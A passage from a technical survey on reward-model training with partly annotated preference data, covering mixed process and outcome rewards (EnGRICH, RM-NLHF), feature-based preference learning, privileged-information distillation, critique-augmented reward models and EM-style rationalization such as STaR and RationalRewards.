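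How often this happens depends on the weight and on how hard the pair is. In a group of $K$ valid outputs, let $g$ be the number with a correct verdict and a good critique, and $w$ the number with a wrong verdict. The advantage of an output with a correct verdict and a worthless critique is

$$\hat{A}_{\text{bad}} = \frac{w - \lambda g}{K} \;\text{ on } D_H, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{bad}} = \frac{w}{K} \;\text{ on } D_O$$

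The signs are opposite whenever $w$ is above zero but below $\lambda g$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the value used in EnGRICH, the output about brevity gets an advantage of 0 on $D_H$ and +0.25 on $D_O$. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore makes opposite signs rarer, but it also reduces the reward for finding the unit error. Opposite signs become more common during training because, as the model improves, more of its groups contain many good outputs and only one or two wrong verdicts. Once all the verdicts in a group are correct, the advantages on $D_O$ are zero and only the annotated pairs still have an effect.

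Dividing by the standard deviation, as RM-NLHF does, gives the label-only pairs more relative weight. The rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 are less spread out than 2, 2, 1, 0, so the division enlarges their advantages more. In the example, the output that praises brevity now gets −0.30 on $D_H$ and +0.58 on $D_O$. Its average advantage would be positive even with equal numbers of annotated and label-only pairs, and about +0.40 with one annotated pair for every four label-only pairs.

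But that is still lower than the +0.58 it would get if every pair used outcome reward alone. Outputs that find the unit error also do better in the mixture, with an average advantage of 0.64 instead of 0.58. The sign flip therefore explains why label-only pairs might reduce the benefit of the rationales, perhaps to almost nothing, but it doesn't by itself explain why a mixture would do worse than using no rationales.

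### Two tests with different results

Wang and colleagues found that training each pair only on what it carries gave worse results than using outcome reward on every pair. They split the HelpSteer3 training data at random into two equal halves and hid the rationales in one. They then trained two open reasoning models for one pass of 150 steps, with process reward on the half that kept its rationales and only outcome reward on the other. They call this naive combination "catastrophic" and attribute the result to the conflicting rewards undermining each other.

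In the paper's appendix, training on the mixture raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 0.5214 to 0.5347. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose about four points, from 0.5757 to 0.6168. The mixture failed only in comparison with leaving the rationales out, which improved both models more and would spare a developer the expense of collecting them.

In a similar ablation in EnGRICH, Li and colleagues removed all process supervision from $D_O$ but kept it on $D_H$. The table compares this version with ordinary outcome reward and the full method. The averages for the ablated version are calculated from the seven published scores.

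| Model and training | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, outcome reward only | 75.16 | 62.28 | 65.93 |
| Qwen3-4B, process supervision on $D_H$ only | 76.90 | 59.80 | 67.19 |
| Qwen3-4B, full EnGRICH | 77.06 | 65.42 | 69.22 |
| Gemma3-12B, outcome reward only | 75.78 | 55.61 | 67.44 |
| Gemma3-12B, process supervision on $D_H$ only | 77.15 | 54.65 | 67.36 |
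| Gemma3-12B, full EnGRICH | 77.71 | 59.85 | 70.32 |

For Gemma3-12B, the mixture gained nothing over outcome reward, but it didn't collapse either. For Qwen3-4B, it gained 1.26 points, a little over a third of the full method's gain. On both models, the mixture did better than outcome reward on HelpSteer3, where the rationales come from, and worse on RewardBench 2. The benefit may be limited to the kind of pair that people annotated, but the evidence is weak. Each HelpSteer3 score is based on about 1,250 pairs, so its standard error is about 1.2 points, and Qwen3-4B also improved by 3.46 points on HREF, an instruction-following benchmark from another source.

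The rationales improved the critiques somewhat, even with Gemma3-12B, where they didn't improve average accuracy. On HelpSteer3 validation pairs, the mixture had a spurious-success rate of 32.72% with Qwen3-4B and 22.14% with Gemma3-12B, compared with 34.17% and 25.81% when the process reward was removed from both sets. The full method lowered the rates further, to 28.09% and 17.14%. The validation pairs resemble the annotated set, which had process supervision in both the mixture and the full method, so training on the other pairs evidently affects critiques on these pairs too. The shortcuts that outcome reward encourages on $D_O$ may carry over to pairs like those in $D_H$, or having five times as many supervised pairs may simply give the model more practice at writing critiques. The ablation can't separate these two explanations.

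### Why the results might differ

The most interesting difference seems to be how the data were split. The RM-NLHF experiment split one dataset randomly into halves, so two nearly identical pairs could push the model in opposite directions. In EnGRICH, the two sets came from different datasets. A model can often identify the kind of pair from its content, so it could learn to write careful critiques for one kind and take shortcuts on another. That would reduce the conflict and might prevent a loss, but it would also defeat the purpose of the rationales, since the developer wants careful critiques on every kind of pair.

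The EnGRICH ablation also keeps two additions to the pure mixture on $D_H$. The first is a retry. If all eight outputs on an annotated pair reach the wrong verdict, the method shows the model which points one of its critiques missed and lets it try again. The second is a rubric writer that learns which points a critique should make. Some of Qwen3-4B's gain over outcome reward may come from these additions. The process rewards also differ, since RM-NLHF gives a critique either full credit or none, while EnGRICH gives partial credit according to how many points in a generated rubric the critique covers.

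Dividing by the standard deviation favours the label-only pairs, and it can also make the process reward's penalties very large. If all eight verdicts on an annotated pair are correct and the judge accepts seven critiques, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 after division, whether $\lambda$ is 1 or 0.1, because the weight cancels out. The judge in RM-NLHF isn't always right, so some of these large penalties will fall on sound critiques. Without the division, as in EnGRICH, the eighth critique would get −0.875 at $\lambda = 1$ and about −0.09 at $\lambda = 0.1$. But the division can't fully explain the poor result either, because in the same paper, the same kind of process reward beat outcome reward when Wang and colleagues applied it to all of HelpSteer3.

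The length of training may also have mattered. When every HelpSteer3 pair had a process reward, the advantage over outcome reward became stable only after about 70 of the 150 steps. With process reward on half the pairs, the advantage might take longer to appear. That could explain the lack of a gain, but again not a loss. Neither paper reports how much its averages vary between repeated runs, so a small difference in either direction is hard to interpret.

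The two results are thus compatible with the view that the naive mixture wastes much of the value of the rationales, and in some settings may be worse than ignoring them. A useful experiment would be to hide 80% of the rationales in a fully annotated dataset, once at random and once by subject, while keeping the model, the reward and the number of steps the same. If the random split did much worse, conflicting rewards on similar pairs would be the likely cause. If both did equally badly, it would be natural to change the division by the standard deviation next.

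### Simple repairs

It doesn't help to even out the two sets by giving every correct output on $D_O$ the average process bonus, for instance 0.5, because GRPO compares outputs only within a group. The rewards on the sunlight pair would become 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and the output that praises brevity would get an advantage of +0.375, more than before. With division by the standard deviation, its advantage would stay at +0.58. A bonus that is the same for all correct outputs can't separate the two critiques that found the error from the one that didn't.

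Another option is to leave out the label-only pairs. Trained for a single pass on just the 12,000 annotated pairs, the method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* came within 0.07 points of outcome reward on all 60,000 with Qwen3-4B, and within 0.84 points with Gemma3-12B. But it didn't beat outcome reward on either model, so a developer who already has the labels would gain little in accuracy by discarding them.

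Keeping all the pairs and removing the conflict requires a separate score for each critique on $D_O$, where there is no human text to compare it with. Wang and colleagues get these scores from MetaRM, an auxiliary model trained on the annotated half to predict them. In the same experiment on HelpSteer3, MetaRM raised the averages from 0.5347 to 0.5552 and from 0.6168 to 0.6356.

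## How can rationales help a reward model that outputs only a number?

MetaRM scores critiques, so it can only help a reward model that writes them. A scalar reward model won't receive human rationales once it is in use, so a rationale can only help by changing the model's parameters during training. Researchers have tried turning the rationale into a statement about features and showing it to a second model that teaches the reward model. They have also tried appending critiques to the responses that the reward model reads.

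### A reason as a constraint on the weights

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = w \cdot \phi$, and the features are brevity, plainness and accuracy. (These are the features from the earlier gradient calculation, with length and chattiness reversed to make the signs easier.) On the sunlight pair, A leads B by one point on each, so the label tells us only that

$$w_b + w_p + w_a > 0$$

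The weights that satisfy this form a half-space, one side of a plane through the origin. If every direction of $w$ was equally likely beforehand, the label rules out half of them. The remaining weights include some strange ones, such as $(3, -1, -1)$, which would describe someone who strongly prefers brevity and slightly prefers errors.

Now the annotator adds "because it was more accurate". If this means that accuracy contributed most to A's lead, then $w_a > w_b$ and $w_a > w_p$. Each of the three features was equally likely beforehand to be the main one, so her reason leaves a third of the half-space, or one sixth of all directions. In her full sentence, she also said that the error outweighed B's extra detail. This means she counted brevity against A, so $w_b < 0$, which leaves about one thirteenth of all directions. Without any reasons, getting from a half to a thirteenth would take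 almost three more comparisons, even if each one split the remaining directions exactly in two. Later rationales would usually help less, since hearing "accuracy" a second time rules out little that is new.

In this setting, it is easy to train on data where only some pairs have reasons. A pair contributes one inequality if it has no reason and several if it has one. These inequalities don't conflict as long as the annotator is consistent.

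### Asking which feature mattered

Real annotators aren't perfectly consistent, so Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, replaced the hard cuts with probabilities. They wanted to learn how a person would like an autonomous car to drive. The person watched two simulated trajectories, picked the better one and named the feature most responsible for the choice. The model of the choice is the Bradley-Terry formula with an extra factor for the person's reliability. For the feature $f$ that the person names, the model is

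$$P(f \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w_f\, |\Delta\phi_f|\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\beta\, w_j\, |\Delta\phi_j|\big)}$$

where $\Delta\phi_f$ is the difference between the two options on feature $f$, and $\beta$ is how reliably people name the right feature. Take two candidate weight vectors for the sunlight pair, $(2, 0, 0)$ for somebody who cares only about brevity and $(0, 0, 2)$ for somebody who cares only about accuracy. Both predict the label with probability 0.88, so the label can't separate them. With $\beta = 1$, the answer "accuracy" has a probability of 0.79 under the second vector and 0.11 under the first. If the two were equally likely before, the second is now 88% likely.

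Basu and colleagues used seven features, such as speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. In simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 queries, asking both questions recovered the weights better than asking for comparisons alone, whether or not the simulated answers were noisy. Ten students then answered 20 queries of each kind. In new situations, they chose the trajectory learned from the queries that asked both questions 74% of the time. The study was small, and it held the number of queries equal without controlling for the time people spent on them.

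In a pilot, people's choices were also more consistent with their estimated weights when they had to name a feature. The reliability factor for the choice was 5.65 with the feature question and 1.6 without it. For a reward gap of 0.5, that means picking the better option 94% of the time instead of 69%. Asking for a reason may not have caused this difference, because the algorithm chose different pairs for the two conditions. With feature questions, it favoured pairs that differed in only a few respects, which are easier to judge.

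People in this study could answer "I don't know" to the feature question, in which case the algorithm updated on the comparison alone. The study therefore tests partial coverage, although reasons were missing because people were unsure, whereas in mixed preference data they are missing because of the budget. In simulations with one set of true weights, allowing skips raised the probability assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8, so a reason from someone who doesn't know seems to be worse than no reason. But the probability dropped to 0.23 when the algorithm anticipated skips while choosing its queries. The researchers suspect that anticipating skips interacted badly with their rule for selecting queries, so the drop is probably not very relevant to training on a fixed dataset.

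### Learning from what people leave out

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses what people leave out of their reasons. If someone prefers a mushroom for its colour and doesn't mention its weight, the method assumes that weight didn't matter. It then creates new training pairs by swapping the unmentioned features between the two options while keeping the label. If the person names one of six features, a single comparison can yield up to 31 extra pairs.

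On the sunlight pair, one such swap gives a long, accurate answer that still beats a short, inaccurate one, which is exactly what the label alone failed to teach. Taken together, the swaps imply that

$$w_a > |w_b| + |w_p|$$

This is a stronger claim than the annotator made. Suppose her true weights are 0.6 for brevity, 0.6 for plainness and 1 for accuracy. She can truthfully name accuracy as her main reason, but if A were long and chatty and B short and plain, B would score 0.2 higher and the swapped pair would have the wrong label. The method is therefore safest when few features matter. Consistent with this, its advantage over plain comparisons in the simulated mushroom task was most apparent when fewer of the six features affected the reward.

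The method asked people which option they preferred on each feature separately, and added a loss for those answers. Removing either the feature answers or the swaps made learning somewhat slower, and plain comparisons did worst. The method also outperformed plain comparisons in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 converted people's written descriptions into a list of relevant features. This conversion matters for free-text rationales because a sentence like "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops" doesn't directly describe a weight.

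A study with 36 people supported the simulations, but it gave participants a reward function and taught them to calculate scores from it. It therefore tested whether people can report weights they have been told, which is easier than explaining their own taste. The evidence on how much time the method takes is also weak. Participants who wrote descriptions and judged each feature took no significantly longer than those who only compared, while participants who judged each feature without writing descriptions did take longer. Adding a writing task is unlikely to save time, so with 12 people in each group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

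A similar idea works on images. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) had a trainer call an agent's action good or bad and mark the parts of the screen that mattered. Their method, EXPAND, blurred everything else and trained the agent to value its actions the same way on the blurred and original screens. With simulated feedback, EXPAND needed roughly a third fewer samples in three of five games than methods that used only good-or-bad judgments. Blurring or cropping without regard to the marked regions didn't help, so it mattered which regions the trainer marked. However, EXPAND doesn't train a reward model on pairs, and its agents also received the game's own reward.

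The explanations also took little extra time. In 30 minutes, human trainers gave an average of 2,405 plain judgments or 2,026 with explanations, so each explained judgment took about 1.2 times as long. Software had already outlined the objects on the screen, and trainers mostly had to deselect the irrelevant ones.

Neither Peng and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues mixed explained and unexplained judgments. The closest test was a baseline in the EXPAND experiments, where a separate network predicted the important regions on screens that nobody had marked. This baseline improved on plain feedback only in Pong and hurt performance in the more visually complex games.

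All this work assumes that the developer can list the features beforehand and measure them. That's reasonable for a car's speed or a mushroom's colour, but the accuracy of a language model's response can't be directly measured or adjusted. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping a property such as toxicity between two texts may be hard. A developer could ask a language model to rewrite response B with the correct unit, but would then have to check that nothing else had changed.

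### A teacher that reads the rationale

Privileged information, which is anything a learner can use in training but not afterwards, avoids the need for a feature list. *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) developed a framework for learning from it. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides on that paper, gives a medical example. A model must use a patient's current symptoms to predict the outcome of a treatment after a year, and the training data also record how the symptoms developed over three months. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) explicitly includes explanations as privileged information, so human rationales fit the framework naturally.

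The simplest recipe comes from Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*. A teacher model learns to predict labels from the privileged input. Its predictions are probabilities, called soft labels, and a student model that never receives the privileged input learns from a mixture of these and the original labels. For a scalar reward model, let $s$ be the teacher's probability that the preferred response is better, and let $\lambda$ be the weight on the teacher. The loss is

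$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(1 - \lambda + \lambda s\big) \log \sigma(\Delta r) - \lambda (1 - s) \log \sigma(-\Delta r), \qquad \Delta r = r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the Bradley-Terry loss. With $\lambda = 1$ and all weights at zero, the negative gradient with respect to the weights is $(s - 0.5)\,\Delta\phi$, compared with $0.5\,\Delta\phi$ for an ordinary label. If two responses differ only in length and the teacher gives the preferred one a probability of $s = 0.55$, the gradient on the student's length weight is a tenth as large as it would be with the label.

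But a soft label changes only how strongly a pair updates the student. However good the teacher is, the student still learns from the sunlight pair to value brevity as much as accuracy. It can learn that accuracy matters more only from how the teacher's confidence varies across many pairs. The soft label loses much of the rationale's detail, including which clause was wrong. Some of what remains may be available without a rationale, because HelpSteer3 annotators already grade how much better one response is than the other.

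A rationale can also reveal to the teacher which response won. The sunlight rationale, for example, includes the judgment that the error outweighs B's extra detail. With such sentences as input, a teacher can be almost certain on every pair, which makes its soft labels nearly the same as the hard ones. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the verdict from the text, for example by keeping the named fault but not whether it was decisive.

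### The promised learning rate

The theoretical attraction is faster learning. In the ordinary case, a model's excess error falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ examples, while in favourable cases it falls like $1/n$. To reach 0.001 (ignoring constants), the slow rate needs a million examples and the fast one a thousand. Lopez-Paz and colleagues assume that the teacher learns at the fast rate and that the student learns from the teacher at a rate of $1/n^{\alpha}$. The student's error then satisfies

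$$R(f_s) - R(f) \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{F}_s| + |\mathcal{F}_t|}{n^{\alpha}}\right) + \varepsilon_l + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $|\mathcal{F}_s|$ and $|\mathcal{F}_t|$ measure how flexible the student and teacher are, $\varepsilon_t$ is the error that the best possible teacher would still make, and $\varepsilon_l$ is how far the student must fall short of the teacher. The rate improves only if $\alpha$ is greater than one half and the teacher is simple and accurate. Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that soft labels generally make $\alpha$ large enough because they contain more information than hard ones, but they don't prove it. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, also obtain the faster rate only under conditions on the privileged data. A language model reading free text is hardly a simple teacher, so the theorem gives little reason to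 expect a faster rate here.

In simulations by Lopez-Paz and colleagues, each example had 50 features, three of which determined the label, and the teacher saw only those three. When the same three features mattered in every example, learning from the teacher raised the student's accuracy from 89% to 97% with 200 training examples. When a different three mattered each time, the student's accuracy rose only from 55% to 56%, even though the teacher reached 96%.

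Preference rationales cite both qualities that recur across thousands of pairs, such as accuracy, and details that may never appear again, such as a wrong unit in one clause of response B. The simulation is probably too pessimistic about the second kind, because its student was a linear model and the deciding features were random. A language model can often tell from the prompt which qualities are likely to matter.

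*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) gives a more modest account of what transfers, in which privileged information, such as textual descriptions of images, separates easy training examples from hard ones. It assumes that what is easy for the teacher is also easy for the student. This would be useful on preference pairs where the annotator barely had a preference, but it wouldn't explain her choices in the other pairs.

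### Why the gains tend to fade

Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, repeated several of these experiments and were not convinced that the privileged data helped. In one simulation, distillation beat ordinary training by 95% to 87% with 200 examples, but with 2,000 both reached 95%. In a digit-recognition experiment, the advantage disappeared when the models trained for longer. They also examined TRAM, a method that gives a network one output that uses the privileged data and another that doesn't. Replacing the privileged data with zeros made no difference, so the gain came from the architecture.

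They then tried four real datasets. The scores below are accuracies for the last two and a rescaled ranking measure for the first two.

| Dataset | No privileged data | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Buyers | 63.13 | 62.88 | 73.23 |
| Heart Disease | 61.64 | 61.11 | 67.38 |
| NASA asteroids | 90.28 | 90.29 | 91.35 |
| Smoker or Drinker | 69.05 | 69.09 | 73.08 |

The teacher was better every time, but the student never meaningfully gained. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) defines the potential of privileged information as the gap between a model that always has it and one that never does. The deployed model may not realise that potential, and on these four datasets it realised almost none. With preference rationales, even the potential would be hard to interpret, because a model can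 appear excellent just by reading the verdict in the rationale.

The fading is to be expected if soft labels mainly reduce noise. If short answers win 55% of the comparisons that differ only in length, enough ordinary labels will also average to 0.55. With a teacher's soft labels, the student needs fewer examples to learn this. The teacher's advantage could last longer on preference data if biases in the dataset keep irrelevant features from averaging out, but none of these experiments tested that.

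For missing data, Lopez-Paz and colleagues propose that each step use all the examples that have the information it requires. The teacher would train on $D_H$, and the student would use soft labels on $D_H$ and ordinary labels on all examples. This is the masked loss again, with the teacher's probability in place of the human text. They didn't test this proposal. In their semi-supervised experiment, only 300 of the 50,000 images had labels, but every image had its privileged version, so the teacher could label them all. That improved the student, whereas distilling on just the 300 labelled images did not. A teacher that needs a human rationale can't produce soft labels for $D_O$, because its examples have no rationales.

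### Critiques as part of the input

A developer can also leave the scalar model as it is and give it more to read. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had language models write a critique $c$ of each response, appended it to the response, and trained on

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+, c^+) - r(x, y^-, c^-) - m\big)$$

where the margin $m$ is larger when the annotator had a stronger preference. The same language model also wrote critiques of the test responses, so unlike a privileged input, the critique is still there when the reward model is in use.

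The experiments used 5,000 training pairs, critiques from six language models, and three starting points for the reward model. When the reward model started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning problems from 54.5% to 75.0%, while critiques by a small LLaMA 2 chat model lowered it to 43.1%. Critiques were less useful when the starting model had already been trained on a lot of preference data. That model's accuracy on reasoning and on safety fell no matter which of the six models wrote the critiques.

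The paper's most striking claim is that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs, because 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques beat 200,000 without. This ratio probably shouldn't be applied to human rationales, because the model with critiques also had GPT-4 Turbo's opinion of every test response. The baseline was also oddly weak. With 5,000 pairs and no critiques, the 35-billion-parameter base model got only 25% of the easy chat comparisons right, well below chance, but scores on those comparisons reached about 91% with 10,000 pairs. When the critiques came from the weaker Command R+, their advantage had mostly disappeared by 200,000 pairs.

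Every model in these experiments had critiques on all its pairs or on none. With human critiques on only 20% of pairs, the training and test inputs would no longer match, because the model would learn to use critiques on $D_H$ and then have to score responses without them. It might also learn less from the annotated pairs than from the others. If the critiques clearly identify which response has the error, the model can soon separate the two scores by four points from the critiques alone. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score difference then shrinks in size from 0.5 to 0.018, so the model learns little more from the responses themselves.

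Hiding the critique at random during training would give the model practice at scoring responses without one, but the model would then learn little more from the annotated pairs than from their labels alone. The sunlight rationale would also need to be split, because it compares A with B and this format requires a separate critique of each. The human text can help at test time only if every new response comes with similar text, which a model would have to write.

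## Can a model write the missing rationales?

A language model can write a rationale for every label-only pair before training starts. At the GPT-5 mini price given earlier, 48,000 rationales of 1,000 billed tokens each would cost about $100. But nobody recorded why the annotators chose as they did, so the model has to guess the reason from the pair and the label. Statisticians call an unrecorded quantity like this a latent variable, and their standard way of handling one explains much about when the guesses help.

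### The reason as a hidden variable

Let $u$ stand for a prompt and its two responses. A generative reward model with parameters $\theta$ writes a rationale $h$ with probability $p_\theta(h \mid u)$ and then gives the verdict $l$ with probability $p_\theta(l \mid u, h)$. The probability of both is the product, $p_\theta(h, l \mid u)$. On an annotated pair we know $h$ and $l$, so training can raise that product directly. On a label-only pair we know only $l$ and need the sum over all possible rationales, as before. The log-likelihood of all the data is therefore

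$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_{D_H} \log p_\theta(h, l \mid u) \;+\; \sum_{D_O} \log \sum_{h} p_\theta(h \mid u)\, p_\theta(l \mid u, h)$$

In rationale-augmented DPO, a missing rationale dropped out of the likelihood because it came after the label. Here the rationale comes first and the verdict depends on it, so the likelihood still includes a sum over possible rationales.

Nobody can compute a sum over every possible text, but we can raise a lower bound on it. Take any distribution $q(h)$ over rationales, which may depend on the label as well as the pair, and multiply and divide by it:

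$$\log \sum_h q(h)\, \frac{p_\theta(h, l \mid u)}{q(h)} \;\ge\; \sum_h q(h) \log \frac{p_\theta(h, l \mid u)}{q(h)}$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Splitting the product inside the right-hand side gives

$$\log p_\theta(l \mid u) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(l \mid u, h)\big] \;-\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(h) \,\|\, p_\theta(h \mid u)\big)$$

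The first term is high when the rationales in $q$ predict the label. The second is a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ departs from what the model would write without knowing the label. The bound becomes exact when $q$ equals the model's own posterior, meaning its beliefs about the reason once it knows the choice:

$$p_\theta(h \mid u, l) = \frac{p_\theta(h \mid u)\, p_\theta(l \mid u, h)}{p_\theta(l \mid u)}$$

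### From the bound to a training procedure

A developer can raise the bound by alternating between $q$ and the model. Holding the model fixed, she looks for rationales that fit the labels. Holding the rationales fixed, she trains the model on them. This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, and for preference pairs it works roughly as follows:

1. A writer model reads a label-only pair together with its label and proposes one or more rationales.
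2. A checker tries to recover the label from each rationale. The developer discards the rationales that fail, or gives them less weight.
3. The reward model learns to produce the surviving rationales and the verdicts from the pairs alone, without seeing the labels first. The annotated pairs join at this step with their human text.

Suppose the reward model considers three rationales on the sunlight pair, with the invented probabilities below.

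| Rationale | Probability before the label | Chance that it leads to A | Probability after the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's speed of light has the wrong unit | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| A is shorter | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| B gives more detail | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The model chooses A with a probability of 0.66. Retraining it until it writes each rationale with the probability in the last column raises this to 0.86, a large improvement by the measure that EM maximises. But the probability of the rationale about brevity also rises, from 0.50 to 0.68, and it is still two and a half times as likely as the one about the unit. Training on the label removes the rationale that favours B, but further rounds would never change the ratio between the other two, because they predict the label equally well.

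The average outcome reward on a pair is $p_\theta(l \mid u)$, a sum over rationales, and EM maximises the logarithm of this same sum. If the reward model writes rationales without seeing the label and keeps those that lead to the right verdict, the ones it keeps are exact samples from the posterior. Training on them then differs from outcome reward mainly in how much weight each pair gets. A machine-written rationale can therefore add something only if the model writing it has information that the reward model lacks, or if seeing the label helps it produce a reason that the reward model would seldom produce unaided.

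The second advantage matters most when correct answers are rare. A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts needs about fifty attempts to produce one usable solution, whereas a model given the answer may produce one on the first attempt. A preference pair has only two possible verdicts, so most pairs yield some correct outputs even without the label. The label therefore helps mainly on pairs where the model consistently picks the wrong response.

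### When the annotated pairs are different

The likelihood above ignores how pairs came to have rationales. That is safe if, among pairs with the same content and label, the chance of having a rationale doesn't depend on what the rationale would have been. With $m = 1$ for an annotated pair, the condition is

$$p(m \mid u, l, h) = p(m \mid u, l)$$

The earlier condition for masking was that any reason for a missing rationale be visible in the pair. Statisticians call this "missing at random". Mixtures in which all the rationales come from HelpSteer3 might meet this condition, even though the rationales aren't missing at random in the everyday sense.

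That wouldn't be very reassuring, because the condition doesn't require the annotated pairs to cover the same subjects as the others. HelpSteer3's rationales hardly touch on safety, for example, so a model that learned to write rationales from them would have little basis for explaining why somebody would prefer a refusal. Suppose a prompt asks how to open a neighbour's lock, response A politely declines, response B explains, and a safety dataset marks A as better. The model could write that A won because it was brief and courteous, which fits the label and resembles many HelpSteer3 rationales.

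The condition itself can also fail. Datasets give annotators different instructions, so two groups could choose the same response for different reasons, one because it was helpful and the other because it was harmless. If the model is given the pair but not the instructions, whether the pair has a rationale is related to why the annotator chose the response, and the rationales in $D_H$ are a biased sample for $D_O$.

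A strong pretrained writer may well have learned elsewhere why people refuse dangerous requests, so the problem is probably smaller than for a model that learned about reasons only from $D_H$. A researcher could partly test this with HelpSteer3 by hiding all the rationales on its 8,857 coding pairs, having a writer trained on the other subjects fill them in, and comparing the results with what the coding annotators wrote.

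### Earlier uses of the idea

Zhou, Hu and colleagues applied the hidden-variable approach to written explanations in *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (2020). One model wrote explanations for classification examples, another used them to predict the labels, and each improved the other in turn. The method needed only a small set of human explanations to start.

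Two years later, *STaR* by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the step of writing a rationale with the label in view widely known as "rationalization". A language model first tried to solve each problem by reasoning, guided by a few worked examples. When it failed, it received the correct answer as a hint and worked backwards from it to write the reasoning. The model was then trained on the reasoning without the hint, and the cycle repeated.

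Two papers from 2024 brought machine-written critiques into reward models. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues had the reward model critique a response before scoring it. They first trained it to imitate a larger model's critiques, then trained the scoring part on critiques it had written itself, since it would have to rely on those in use. Critic-RM, from *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* by Yu, Chen and colleagues, starts with a model's own critiques and keeps only those that agree with the human preference. It then trains critique writing and reward prediction together. The filtering makes Critic-RM similar to the second step of the EM procedure.

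### Preference-anchored rationalization

The closest match to the whole procedure is *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which covers reward models for images. It derives the lower bound given above and builds a training method from it, called Preference-Anchored Rationalization. The training data had no human rationales, only preference labels for 30,000 pairs of edited images and 50,000 pairs of images generated from text.

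In the first step, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open 32-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, wrote the rationales. It received the user's request, the two images and a hint stating which one people preferred. It compared the images on aspects such as faithfulness to the request and visual quality, gave each image a score from 1 to 4 and named a winner on each aspect, and ended with a summary. In the second step, the same model read only the request and the finished rationale and predicted which image people preferred. The prediction matched the human label for about 72% of the rationales, and the researchers discarded the rest. In the third step, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the remaining rationales without the hint.

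Many uses of a reward model require a score for a single image, so Wang and colleagues also had the 32-billion-parameter model assess each image separately, using the filtered comparison as a guide. They trained the smaller model on both kinds of text. The table shows how often this model and three others agreed with human preferences on five tests. In plain distillation, a small model learned from the large one's judgments on the same amount of data, without the preference-anchored steps.

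| Model | MMRB2, generation | MMRB2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, generation | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Small model, plain distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| Large model (the writer) | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| RationalRewards | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |

The small model beat its own teacher on all five tests, although only by 0.1 points on the first. A student that only copied its teacher's judgments would be unlikely to do that, so the human labels must have contributed something. The small model was also more useful for training an image generator. Training with RationalRewards as the reward raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 60.97 to 70.34 on UniGenBench++, a test of how well images follow instructions. Using the large model as the judge raised it to 66.53,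 and using a scalar reward called MultiReward left it at 60.12, slightly below its starting score.

It's less clear what the rationales contributed. Plain distillation trails RationalRewards by 4.7 to 17.3 points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the rationalization process drives the gains and that access to a larger teacher isn't enough to explain them. But plain distillation apparently didn't use the human labels. The large model disagrees with people on roughly a quarter to a third of the test pairs, so a student copying it would learn many wrong verdicts. The advantage of RationalRewards could come from learning the right verdicts, with the reasons adding little.

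Two further baselines would separate these explanations. One would train the small model on the same 80,000 labels without any rationales. The other would have the large model judge the pairs without seeing the labels and keep only the outputs whose verdicts match them, which would isolate the effect of showing it the label. A comparison with EditReward-7B, a scalar reward model, is suggestive at best. A version of RationalRewards built on a 7-billion-parameter base beat it on all three editing tests, by 1.3 to 10 points, with much less preference data. The researchers attribute that efficiency to the teacher's prior knowledge, which the rationales pass on to the student. To improve on the teacher's rationales, a human rationale would have to add information that the 32-billion-parameter teacher lacks.

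### How far machine-written rationales stretch the data

Just and colleagues measured how much adding rationales to DPO can reduce the number of labelled pairs it needs. The model that wrote their rationales also saw the label, but they didn't filter its output. They trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models on 1,000 to 12,000 pairs and had GPT-4o compare the models' responses with those of the model before preference training. On the Orca pairs, plain DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% with 9,000 pairs. With rationales, the model reached the same rate with 3,000 pairs and eventually passed 66%. A model trained on 1,000 pairs with rationales also produced better responses on average than a plain DPO model trained on 11,000.

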